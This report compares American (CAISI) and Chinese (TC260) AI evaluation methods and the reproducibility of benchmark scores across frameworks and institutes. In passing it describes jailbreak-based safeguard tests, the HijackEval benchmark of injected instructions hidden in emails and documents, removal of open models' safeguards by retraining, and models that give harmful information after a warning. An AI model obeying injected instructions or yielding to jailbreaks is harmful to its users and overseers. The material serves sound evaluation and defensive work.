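Under this method, a model's figure depends on which other models are in the test. If scores on a benchmark range from 40 to 80 per cent, a model that scores 60 per cent gets a figure of 0.5. If the evaluator then adds a model that scores zero, the first model's figure rises to 0.75, although its answers have not changed.

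CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, its chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. CAISI publishes abilities on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger has about a 91 per cent chance on the same question. Because the method accounts for difficulty, CAISI can estimate a score from part of a benchmark, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive.

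The choice of benchmarks also affects this estimate. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made one country look better. Another evaluator could commit in advance to a different set and rank the models differently. Neither formula is part of Inspect, the framework that ran the tests, so both sides could keep using it for years without agreeing on a formula.

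### What each government wants to know

China's official tests mainly cover what a public AI service may say. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued basic security requirements for generative AI services (TC260-003). A national standard that builds on them, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Companies use these requirements to prepare the security assessments that the Cyberspace Administration expects before a public launch.

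TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, threats to national unity, extremism and pornography. The second covers discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and answers that are too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

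A company has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130, so the company can choose how to distribute the other 870. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

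CAISI tests models with a focus on national security and competition with China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, reported that the company lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of possible risks to "application developers, consumers and U.S. national security". CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones and publishes the differences, without setting a general pass mark.

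CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, introduced a voluntary draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator could follow both this guide and TC260-003, because the guide concerns the quality of a measurement, while TC260-003 sets what a service must achieve.

### One requirement compared: refusing harmful requests

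Both sides test whether a model refuses requests that it should not answer, which makes refusal the easiest requirement to compare in detail.

| | Refusal test in TC260-003 | CAISI's cyber safeguards benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions | The company that provides the service | CAISI |
| Number of questions | A bank of at least 500, with at least 300 drawn for the test | 30 |
| Subjects | The 17 risks in the first two groups, including political content and discrimination | Planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading defences |
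| Pass mark | The model refuses at least 95 per cent | None |
| Check for refusing too much | The model refuses no more than 5 per cent of at least 300 questions from a second bank | Not part of this benchmark |
| Attempts to get past the safeguards | Not specified in the refusal rule | The most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model |
| Marking | Whether the model refuses | Whether it complies fully, and how much relevant detail it gives |

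Under the Chinese rule, with samples of 300 questions, a model may answer no more than 15 that it should refuse and refuse no more than 15 that it should answer. A model that refused everything would therefore fail. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, culture and history, so a company cannot comply simply by blocking these subjects. The model's answers to them must also satisfy the content rules.

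Chance still matters near the pass mark. A model that would refuse exactly 95 per cent of all possible questions has only a slightly better than even chance of passing on a random sample of 300. A model that would refuse 97 per cent passes about 98 times in 100. A developer therefore needs a margin of a few percentage points to be confident of passing.

CAISI's 30 questions could not support such a rule. Each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a model can score 93.3 or 96.7 per cent but nothing in between. The benchmark is better at showing large differences between models, and it tests the safeguards harder. Because a model may agree to a request and then write nothing useful, CAISI also checks separately for keywords that a detailed answer would contain.

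Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks can inflate a result if the evaluator uses the same questions to choose the jailbreak and to score it. Suppose every jailbreak works on 10 per cent of questions, and they succeed or fail independently. On a set of 30 questions, the best of the 30 jailbreaks would score about 22 per cent on average. CAISI guards against this in another benchmark, HijackEval, by choosing each attack on one set of data and testing it on another.

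The two countries would find it harder to agree on what to test than on statistical methods. CAISI has measured what it calls censorship by asking models politically sensitive questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and calculating how many Chinese Communist Party talking points their answers support. It treats a high score as a fault. Training a model to meet the first group of requirements in TC260-003 could well raise that score, so an answer that meets the Chinese standard can count against a model in CAISI's test.

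Outside the official standards, there is more agreement on other dangers. Concordia AI and Z.ai published joint guidance for open models in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. CAISI also tests for the first two.

The Chinese proposal is more demanding than CAISI's practice on testing models without their safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so Tse and colleagues say developers need to do the same before release, as an attacker would, and measure what the model can then do. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed, and presents its safeguard results as a lower bound on the possible misuse. The Chinese document is guidance from a social enterprise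 and a company, not a state requirement, but its procedure is precise enough for specialists from both countries to discuss.

### Tests that open tools cannot bring together

The table lists the main private tests outside classified programmes.

| Test | Who holds the questions | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench | CAISI | Agents rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result |
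| HijackEval | CAISI | Attackers' instructions, hidden in simulated emails, calendars and documents, try to take over an agent |
| Cyber safeguards | CAISI | The number of requests, their general subjects and the marking method |
| Biology safeguards | CAISI | The purpose, and that CAISI measures compliance and detail but not accuracy |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private part | ARC Prize Foundation | The type of reasoning puzzle, from a separate public set |
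| FrontierMath | Mostly Epoch AI and OpenAI, which paid for much of it | A few sample problems |
| Question banks for TC260-003 | Each company | The required risks, minimum numbers and pass marks |

The classified American cyber benchmark and the nuclear evaluations at the national laboratories are even more closed, because outsiders may not learn how they work.

China's TC260 publishes the test procedure but leaves each company to assemble its own question bank, so two Chinese developers can both pass without using any of the same questions. Open benchmarks usually give everyone the same questions but let evaluators change the procedure. A foreign tester could apply the Chinese rules in Inspect or OpenCompass but would have to write a new question bank, and the results would not be directly comparable with a company's own.

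Evaluators keep tests private for two main reasons, which have different consequences for cooperation. The first is that a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers, which is why PortBench is private. CAISI considers this a real concern. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked closer to the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report than on CAISI's set, which included two tests held back from the public. The gap does not prove that any questions leaked, because the two sets also covered different skills. This kind of secrecy can end once an evaluator has a replacement test, and the old questions could then become a shared test.

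Sensitive biology questions may themselves point towards something harmful, and they remain risky even after the test is out of date. Evaluators could at most share the testing method, such as how many requests to use and how to score an answer's level of detail.

CAISI says it plans to release a detailed description of PortBench, but not the test itself. A Chinese laboratory could use the description to build a similar benchmark and run it in Inspect with the same agent and token budget. CAISI and the laboratory would then use the same software and much of the same procedure, but different questions.

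## Whether the same test gives the same score in different frameworks

Evaluators in both countries run benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and CyBench, but not always in the same framework, so their scores are comparable only if the choice of framework makes little difference. In 2023, it made a large difference for Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 per cent on MMLU in one framework and 48.8 per cent in another.

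### Three versions of MMLU

Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran on lm-evaluation-harness, noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores were well below those in Meta's own paper. In 2023 Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference by running eight models through three programs: lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford University's HELM framework, and code from MMLU's Berkeley creators, which Meta had adapted. All three used the same questions and put five solved examples in the prompt, but their prompts differed in small ways. For instance, only lm-evaluation-harness put the word "Choices" above the options and left out the line that named the subject.

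The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. Suppose that on the question about the Earth's atmosphere, where the right option is B, nitrogen, the model gives a probability of 0.40 to "The" as the next word, 0.25 to B, 0.20 to A, and 0.05 each to C and D. HELM had the model write its most probable next word, which here would be "The" and not one of the options. The Berkeley code compared only the four letters, so it would pick B. The lm-evaluation-harness of early 2023 compared whole answers, such as "B. Nitrogen". If the model gives "Oxygen" a probability of 0.9 after A, and "Nitrogen" 0.6 after B, then "A. Oxygen" scores 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 and "B. Nitrogen" scores 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the harness would pick A.

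| Program | What it compares | The model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley code | The four letters | B (0.25 against 0.20 for A) | Right |
| HELM | Every possible next word | "The" | Wrong |
| lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023 | Each letter with its text | A (0.18 against 0.15 for B) | Wrong |

HELM and the Berkeley code can give different scores when a model replies with a stray word such as "The". This hardly affected LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 per cent in HELM and 63.6 per cent in the Berkeley code, probably because the five solved examples had taught it to reply with a letter. The 15-point drop came mainly from scoring whole answers.

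| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

A fixed correction could not have converted one column of scores into another, because whole-answer scoring lowered the strong models' scores and raised the weak models' scores. It also moved Falcon-40B from third place to first. Volunteers then rewrote the MMLU task in lm-evaluation-harness to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole ranking.

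That repair brought the programs' scores closer together, but developers could still choose their own prompts. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM criticized companies for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, citing Google's Gemini Ultra announcement as an example. In response, Stanford ran simple, standardized prompts in HELM and published every prompt and prediction.

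### One total, two perplexities

Sometimes two frameworks measure the same thing and give different scores only because their final calculations differ. In June 2026 Batzner and colleagues gave an example from model compression, where researchers use perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to check how much compression has damaged a model. For Llama-2-7B, the script that came with the compression method GPTQ reports a perplexity of 5.47, while lm-evaluation-harness reports 8.79.

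Both start from the same total loss L, which is the text's log-likelihood with its sign reversed. GPTQ's script divides L by the number of tokens, and lm-evaluation-harness divides it by the number of words:

exp(L / tokens) = 5.47

exp(L / words) = 8.79

Taking logarithms gives a loss of 1.70 per token and 2.17 per word, so the text contains about 1.28 tokens per word (2.17 / 1.70). This ratio is enough to convert one figure into the other, since 5.47 to the power of 1.28 is about 8.8. The MMLU scores could not be converted this way, because the probability of the text after a letter cannot be calculated from the probability of the letter.

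The divisor also changes how models compare. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's per token but 72 per cent of it per word, because Llama splits the same text into more tokens. A researcher who found 5.47 in a paper and then measured 8.79 for a compressed version of Llama might blame the compression for a gap that came entirely from the divisor.

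### The same framework, run twice

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether rerunning a test in the same framework gives the same score. They took HELM's official records for three models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks and reran the tests in HELM on their own machines. For all 42 pairs of model and benchmark, they matched questions by content and compared the scores on each question.

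For one benchmark, Entity-Matching, none of the questions matched between the two runs. In this benchmark, a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. Each run drew 1,000 examples at random from the same files with the same seed. Between the runs, a newer version of pandas, a common library for handling tables, had changed the order of the rows, so the positions selected by the seed now held different products. Both runs numbered their examples the same way, so an evaluator who matched them by number would have compared unrelated questions without any warning.

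The largest mismatch among the comparable pairs was Pythia's result on a test of reasoning from stated facts and rules. In the official run, HELM reached the model through Together.ai, a commercial host, and Pythia scored zero. Each reply began with a line break, which was the test's stop sequence, so HELM removed the whole reply before scoring it. The rerun used Hugging Face's software, which returned replies with text in them, and Pythia got a low score instead of zero.

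On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 per cent of the marks agreed. Its settings deliberately let chance affect the model's words. If a question has a probability p of being marked right in each run, the two marks agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, two independent runs will agree on whether it got the question right 50 per cent of the time when p is 0.5 and about 92 per cent of the time when p is 0.04. These disagreements need not affect the overall score, because the questions a run gains by luck tend to offset those it loses. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the official records kept one reply per question and the rerun kept five.

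Some differences, mostly in Pythia's answers, remained after Batzner and colleagues accounted for these cases. They suspected the software that ran the model but could not rule out other causes, such as numerical precision or a different copy of the model. The three models are small and old, and newer ones may behave more consistently. But every mismatch was between two users of the same framework, and the two causes the researchers traced most fully were in other people's software.

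### Agents with different scaffolds

For agents, the choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of framework. Batzner and colleagues collected results on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent tries to reproduce the findings of published research from the original code. Two of Anthropic's models ran in two scaffolds, with these success rates:

| Model | In Claude Code | In CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
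| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

The newer model is 36 points ahead in one scaffold and 9 points behind in the other. With 45 tasks, the 9-point deficit is only four tasks and could be chance, but the 36-point lead is 16 tasks and almost certainly is not.

On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 45.1 per cent of tasks in both Codex and OpenClaw, at an average cost per task of $0.70 in Codex and $1.00 in OpenClaw. In the benchmark's own scaffold, it solved 36.6 per cent at an average of $2.30. These figures come from public leaderboards, not a controlled experiment, so other settings may have differed too. They still suggest that a score can depend on the scaffold as well as the model and the benchmark.

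### What happened when governments ran the same tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint testing exercises since 2024, using Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which has no connection with the Chinese company that makes Kimi. The first, in October and November 2024, was the simplest. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results:

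| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no solved examples |
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four solved examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no solved examples |

On GSM8K, all three teams asked for step-by-step reasoning and supplied eight solved examples, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had extracted answers differently and set different limits on reasoning length. After they removed these differences, the two scores were 0.2 points apart.

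The American team spent extra time improving its prompt for SQuAD 2.0, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was more than 9 points higher than the British team's. Both scores are correct, but the British score measures what the model does with plain instructions, while the American score measures what it can do with a refined prompt. The institutes' remedy was to report the range of scores from different prompts.

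The pilot cannot show whether Inspect and Project Moonshot give different scores on the same test, because the institutes used both tools but published the scores by country, not by tool.

### Sharing software speeds up review but does not settle the marking

In the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, the institutes agreed on the prompts for the cybersecurity tests before they began. The UK institute ran the tests in Inspect, and the other members read the logs in the same program. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this sped up the review and saved time that teams might otherwise have spent reconciling their interpretations. The exercise is good evidence that a common framework makes results easier to read, but it provides little evidence about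 whether separate teams would get the same score, because one team produced all the results.

The other half of the exercise tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, kept their safeguards in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages in Project Moonshot. A third model judged the replies, and people from the member institutes marked them again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the human markers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of replies in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

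Japan's results show how much this can change a score. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the judge accepted 359 of the first model's replies and 389 of the second's. Human markers given the same replies accepted 319 and 370. The second model therefore led by 30 replies according to the judge and by 51 according to the human markers.

Human markers also had difficulties. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds when they looked again. The Canadian team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies by Canadian law. Copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about them no longer tested whether a model would help with copyright infringement. American and Chinese markers would disagree far more widely about political speech, whichever framework collected the replies.

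Japan and Australia also reran the tests in their own languages on slightly different systems, but the main findings do not include a comparison of their scores with Singapore's. Other members had less independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya, which marked the Kiswahili replies, did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

### Common settings for agents

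The third exercise moved on to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one led by Singapore using Project Moonshot and the other led by the UK using Inspect. In the second part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, called E and F, on CyBench and on Intercode, a set of 79 mostly easier hacking tasks. They used CAISI's code for CyBench and agreed on the starting settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for the command line and Python. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

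The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success. Rewording the agent's instructions and removing the Python tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, which is reassuring for evaluators who cannot match every detail. But without the tool, the agents ran Python from the command line, and on Intercode Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F used 120 times as many. Under a tight token limit, many of those runs would have ended early and counted as failures.

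Raising the temperature worsened Model E's results but not Model F's, though the list of best practices at the end of the report reverses the two models. Seah and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because two other controls, which the agreed settings had not covered, restricted Model F to its more probable words. Model E had no such restriction, so the same temperature allowed the two models different amounts of randomness.

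Because the institutes shared task files, they also shared the mistakes in them. One Intercode prompt gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the agents' computers could not reach, and both models failed every attempt. If three institutes run such tasks in the same way, their scores will agree but will underestimate the model's ability.

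The results are broken down by model, benchmark and setting, but not by institute. Only the pilot, run before the teams had aligned their methods, clearly shows how much separate teams' results differ on the same test.

Marking remained a problem in the Singaporean part, where agents faced requests involving fraud or private data. Depending on the language, one model judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of the runs and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both judges were generally more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since run a joint follow-up on agents that leak data during routine work, partly because people can disagree about the same task.

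### China and the network

China is still not a member. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) listed Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. By then the group had renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and completed its first guide to best practice. The group has run its tests in Chinese without a Chinese institute. In the second exercise, Australia marked the Mandarin replies and Canada marked the Cantonese ones.

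Outsiders can still use much of the material. Singapore has published the datasets and measures from the second exercise through Project Moonshot, and CAISI's CyBench code is public. A laboratory in Shanghai could repeat some of the work, but it would not be part of the exchange of code and logs that explained the gap on GSM8K.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's and CAISI's CyBench scores for DeepSeek-R1-0528 differ by 10.5 points, a similar gap that nobody has explained. In the third exercise, Models E and F solved about a tenth of the CyBench tasks, and their scores varied between attempts with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points. Chance variation is larger for a model that solves a quarter or a third of the tasks, but a 10.5-point gap would still be unusual by chance alone.

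A difference in limits is a more likely cause. Shanghai stopped its agents after 30 messages. In the joint exercise, successful runs on the two hacking benchmarks had a median of 17 to 19 messages but an average of about 28, so some must have been much longer than 30. If DeepSeek's runs followed a similar pattern, Shanghai's limit cut off some attempts that would have succeeded. Either side could check this by running the model again with the other's limit.

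### OpenCompass in the comparison

None of these studies ran OpenCompass, so they cannot show how far its scores differ from those of lm-evaluation-harness or Inspect. Comparing OpenCompass's published scores with a developer's own figures is a poor substitute, because several things may change at once:

- **Questions.** OpenCompass uses only the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If a seventh of the exam had images, and a model answered 50 per cent of the text questions and 36 per cent of the others, OpenCompass would report 50 per cent and a full test 48.
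- **Marking.** OpenCompass may add a model judge to its rules.
- **Scoring of base models.** OpenCompass and the developer may correct for the length of an option differently.
- **Running the model.** The prompt, the temperature, the maximum length of a reply and the program that runs the model may all differ.

A direct test would be cheap. An evaluator could run one downloadable model on GPQA Diamond in both OpenCompass and Inspect, save the replies, and have each framework mark both sets. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

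| | Marked by OpenCompass | Marked by Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the OpenCompass run | 74% | 70% |
| Replies from the Inspect run | 73% | 69% |

In this example, the published scores would be 74 and 69 per cent. Reading across the rows shows that marking accounts for 4 of the 5 points between them, and reading down the columns shows that the prompt, the settings and chance together account for the other point. Repeating the runs would show how much of that point is due to chance.

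CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's GPQA Diamond scores, which gives some reason to expect different frameworks to agree closely on tests with short answers. However, the match probably reflects an effort to use the same settings.

### Which causes a shared framework removes

The causes fall into three groups, according to what happens when two evaluators adopt the same framework.

| Cause of different scores | Example | With a shared framework |
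|---|---|---|
| Prompt layout and scoring method | MMLU in 2023: 15 points for LLaMA 65B | Removed, if both run the same version of the task with its defaults |
| Answer extraction | GSM8K: part of a 6.5-point gap | Removed on the same condition |
| Divisor in a formula | Perplexity of 5.47 or 8.79 | Removed on the same condition |
| Effort spent on the prompt | SQuAD 2.0: 9 points | Left to the evaluator, but a full log shows the prompt |
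| Scaffold | CORE-Bench Hard: 36 points for Claude Opus 4.5 | Left to the evaluator, but visible |
| Limits and sampling settings | GSM8K, and probably CyBench | Left to the evaluator, and visible if the log records every setting |
| Choice of model judge | Different error rates for two judges of the same agents | Left to the evaluator, but visible |
| The program or company that runs the model | Pythia's empty replies | Remains |
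| Other software on the machine | 1,000 different shop listings from one seed | Remains, unless both install identical versions |
| Chance | WikiFact | Remains, but repeated runs reduce it |
| Human opinion and national law | Cantonese copyright prompts | Remains |
| Mistakes in the task | A wrong file name in Intercode | Remains, and affects every user in the same way |

The first group explains the most famous case, and a common framework handles it well. This group matters most for multiple-choice tests of base models, which is how evaluators used MMLU in 2023. Evaluators now rely more on agents and model judges, where the largest differences come from choices that a framework leaves open. A shared framework therefore solves a smaller share of the problem than it would have three years ago.

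A framework may not be the most useful thing to share. The American and Singaporean institutes used two different frameworks in one exercise, and closed the gap between their GSM8K scores by reading each other's code and transcripts. American and Chinese evaluators seldom have the chance to do this.

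## What is missing before one side can read and rerun the other's tests

American and Chinese teams that never meet can work only from each other's files, so they need interoperability, meaning that each can read and interpret the other's tests and results, and rerun the tests. For text benchmarks and downloadable models, most of what they need exists, but the main conversion tools don't support OpenCompass, and evaluators rarely publish all their settings. Interoperability is harder to achieve when test questions are secret or access to the models is restricted.

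### A common record for results

Every Eval Ever, the schema that Batzner and colleagues designed, puts results from different frameworks into one form. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich are among the project's leaders, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Its public database holds about 230,000 results. Each record covers one run of a test on one model, in a text format called JSON that programs can read easily, and has five blocks:

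| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, how the project obtained the result, and whether the evaluator also developed the model |
| Model | The model's name and developer, and the online service or local program that ran it |
| Generation settings | Temperature, length limit, stop sequences and similar choices |
| Results | The score, its uncertainty, the possible range and whether a lower score is better |
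| Individual answers (optional) | Prompts, replies, correct answers and marks, plus tool calls for agents |

The results block prevents simple misreadings. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxic-language test, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test.

The project requires few fields, so a record can pass the automatic check without a temperature or a single prompt. A valid record is therefore readable but may not contain enough information to rerun the test. Batzner and colleagues chose this rule because a stricter one would have excluded many existing results.

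### Converters for three frameworks, but not OpenCompass

The project provides converters for Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. The Inspect converter reads a single log. The HELM converter has to combine at least four files, because HELM stores the settings, prompts and scores separately. The lm-evaluation-harness converter can include individual answers only if the evaluator chose to save them during the run.

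Contributors have written 15 more converters for public rankings and particular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Batzner and colleagues' appendix lists none for OpenCompass, FlagEval or EvalScope, so a Chinese team using those frameworks would have to write its own. OpenEval, a separate project, has a different schema for question-level results, with converters for HELM and OpenLLM.

Also, if an answer in an lm-evaluation-harness file has no numerical score, the converter gives it a zero and labels it incorrect. Readers of the converted record cannot tell whether the answer was wrong or its score was missing, so evaluators should publish the original log as well.

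### Who controls the schema

Core maintainers have the final say on Every Eval Ever. Anyone may propose a change to the schema. After a public discussion, the maintainers look for consensus, and if they find none, they decide by majority and record the dissent. People can become maintainers after several contributions, so the rules do not exclude Chinese researchers.

Nobody may edit a record once the project has accepted it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record linked to the old one, or marks the old one as retracted. If a developer contests somebody else's score, the maintainers can label it disputed and invite a new run, but they do not decide which valid run is right. This suits rivals because neither side could erase the other's results from the database.

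So far the database contains many tests of Chinese models but shows little sign of Chinese evaluators. Batzner and colleagues work mainly in Europe and North America, with some in Israel and India, and list no Chinese institution. The database credits 261 results to ByteDance Seed, a research team at TikTok's Chinese parent company, probably because one converter imports the public scores for that team's Multi-SWE-bench. Of the roughly 2,400 records that identify where a model ran, about 160 name a Chinese service.

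Batzner et al. and IBM Research both see a bias towards American models, and note that five companies account for 23 of the 24 most tested systems. Two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. The other system, InternVL2.5-8B, comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Chinese developers could still influence the design, because the schema is only at version 0.2.2. In July 2026, the *Review summary* from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, listed 79 open comments and none resolved. Contributors who used no standard framework had filled in the framework's name inconsistently. Reviewers also pointed out that the schema does not distinguish a score in one language from an average over several, which matters for any comparison of English and Chinese results.

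### Fields that evaluators leave empty

A shared schema helps only if evaluators fill it in. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field had a value in each of the 31 formats in the database, and then averaged the 31 figures:

| Field | Average share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source address or dataset | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
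| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the answer | 23% |
| Model licence | 3% |

This average gives a format with a few dozen records the same weight as one with thousands. When every record counts equally, more than 98 per cent do not identify the platform. The difference is so large because 71 per cent of the records come through alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, which often omit such details. IBM Research gives a reporting rate of 2 per cent for the platform alongside one of under 25 per cent for temperature, but the two rates are averaged differently. When averaged over formats, the platform is reported slightly more often than the temperature.

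*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Its website traces each score to the part of the benchmark it came from. For example, it shows that a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on one section of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. It also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, scores that only the developer has reported, and differences that make two scores hard to compare.

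Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had filled in none of these fields and the outsiders had filled in 16.6 per cent. Some of the missing settings may be in the text of papers, where the software did not find them.

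For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so an American or Chinese reader has no second score to check it against. Several researchers worked on both projects, and the cards use Every Eval Ever's data, so the two sets of findings are not independent.

### Task definitions and prompts

Reading a result is easier than rerunning the test behind it. Every Eval Ever converts results but not tasks, and each framework defines tasks in its own way. A team moving a task from Inspect to OpenCompass normally has to rewrite it by hand.

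Hugging Face has the nearest thing to a shared task file. In February 2026 it launched Community Evals, a system for reporting scores on its site. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that the owner of a benchmark registers it with a file called eval.yaml, which describes in Inspect's format how to run the test. The benchmark's page then gathers scores reported across the site. Anyone can propose a score for any model, but a model's author can hide results on the model's own page, so a missing score does not mean nobody ran the test.

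An eval.yaml file contains settings, not a full program, so OpenCompass's developers could probably write software to read the simpler ones. They would also need a way to get the files, because Hugging Face's site became unreachable from most of mainland China in 2023. Teams there turned to mirrors or Alibaba's ModelScope.

The scores on Hugging Face contain far less detail than the task files. A score needs only a dataset, a task and a value. Every Eval Ever's tool for sending scores there adds a link back to the full record, but it supports just four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K.

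The safest way to record a prompt is to save the final text that the model received. The second team also needs to know which questions the published score covers. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators who tune their prompts to do so on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the published score might therefore cover 40 to 60 of them, and a team that reran all 200 would get a score that isn't directly comparable.

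### The model and the service that runs it

Evaluators don't share a single system for naming models. Every Eval Ever's list of the most tested systems has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each. Its convention puts the developer's name before the model's, but the Inspect converter turns "ollama/qwen2.5:0.5b" into "ollama/qwen2.5-0.5b". Ollama is a program for running models, and Alibaba develops Qwen, so a search by developer could miss the record. Reuel and colleagues maintain a list of alternative names to reconnect such results.

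Even a correct model name may not identify exactly what was tested. The international network warns that companies serving the same model can offer different context lengths (how much text the model can take in at once) or use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It advises evaluators to record the provider and any known details of its set-up, and to compare a few early results with published scores before running the full test.

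If a model is downloadable, a checksum of its files would show whether both sides are testing the same one. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Every Eval Ever includes a checksum for the file of individual answers but has no standard field for a checksum of the model's files. One reviewer has proposed requiring a link to the model files for open models.

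For a closed model, the best substitute is a dated version name, which helps only while the company still offers that version to the second team.

### Model judges

Every Eval Ever can record a model judge's name and instructions when an Inspect log contains them. The international network also asks evaluators to keep the judge's logs and to check the judge's scores against human scores on a representative sample.

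The larger obstacle is access to the models used as judges. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, although Chinese laboratories have published tests of the two companies' models. If an American evaluator uses a closed American model as the judge, a Chinese team may find the test hard to repeat openly. A downloadable judge avoids this problem because both sides can run the same files.

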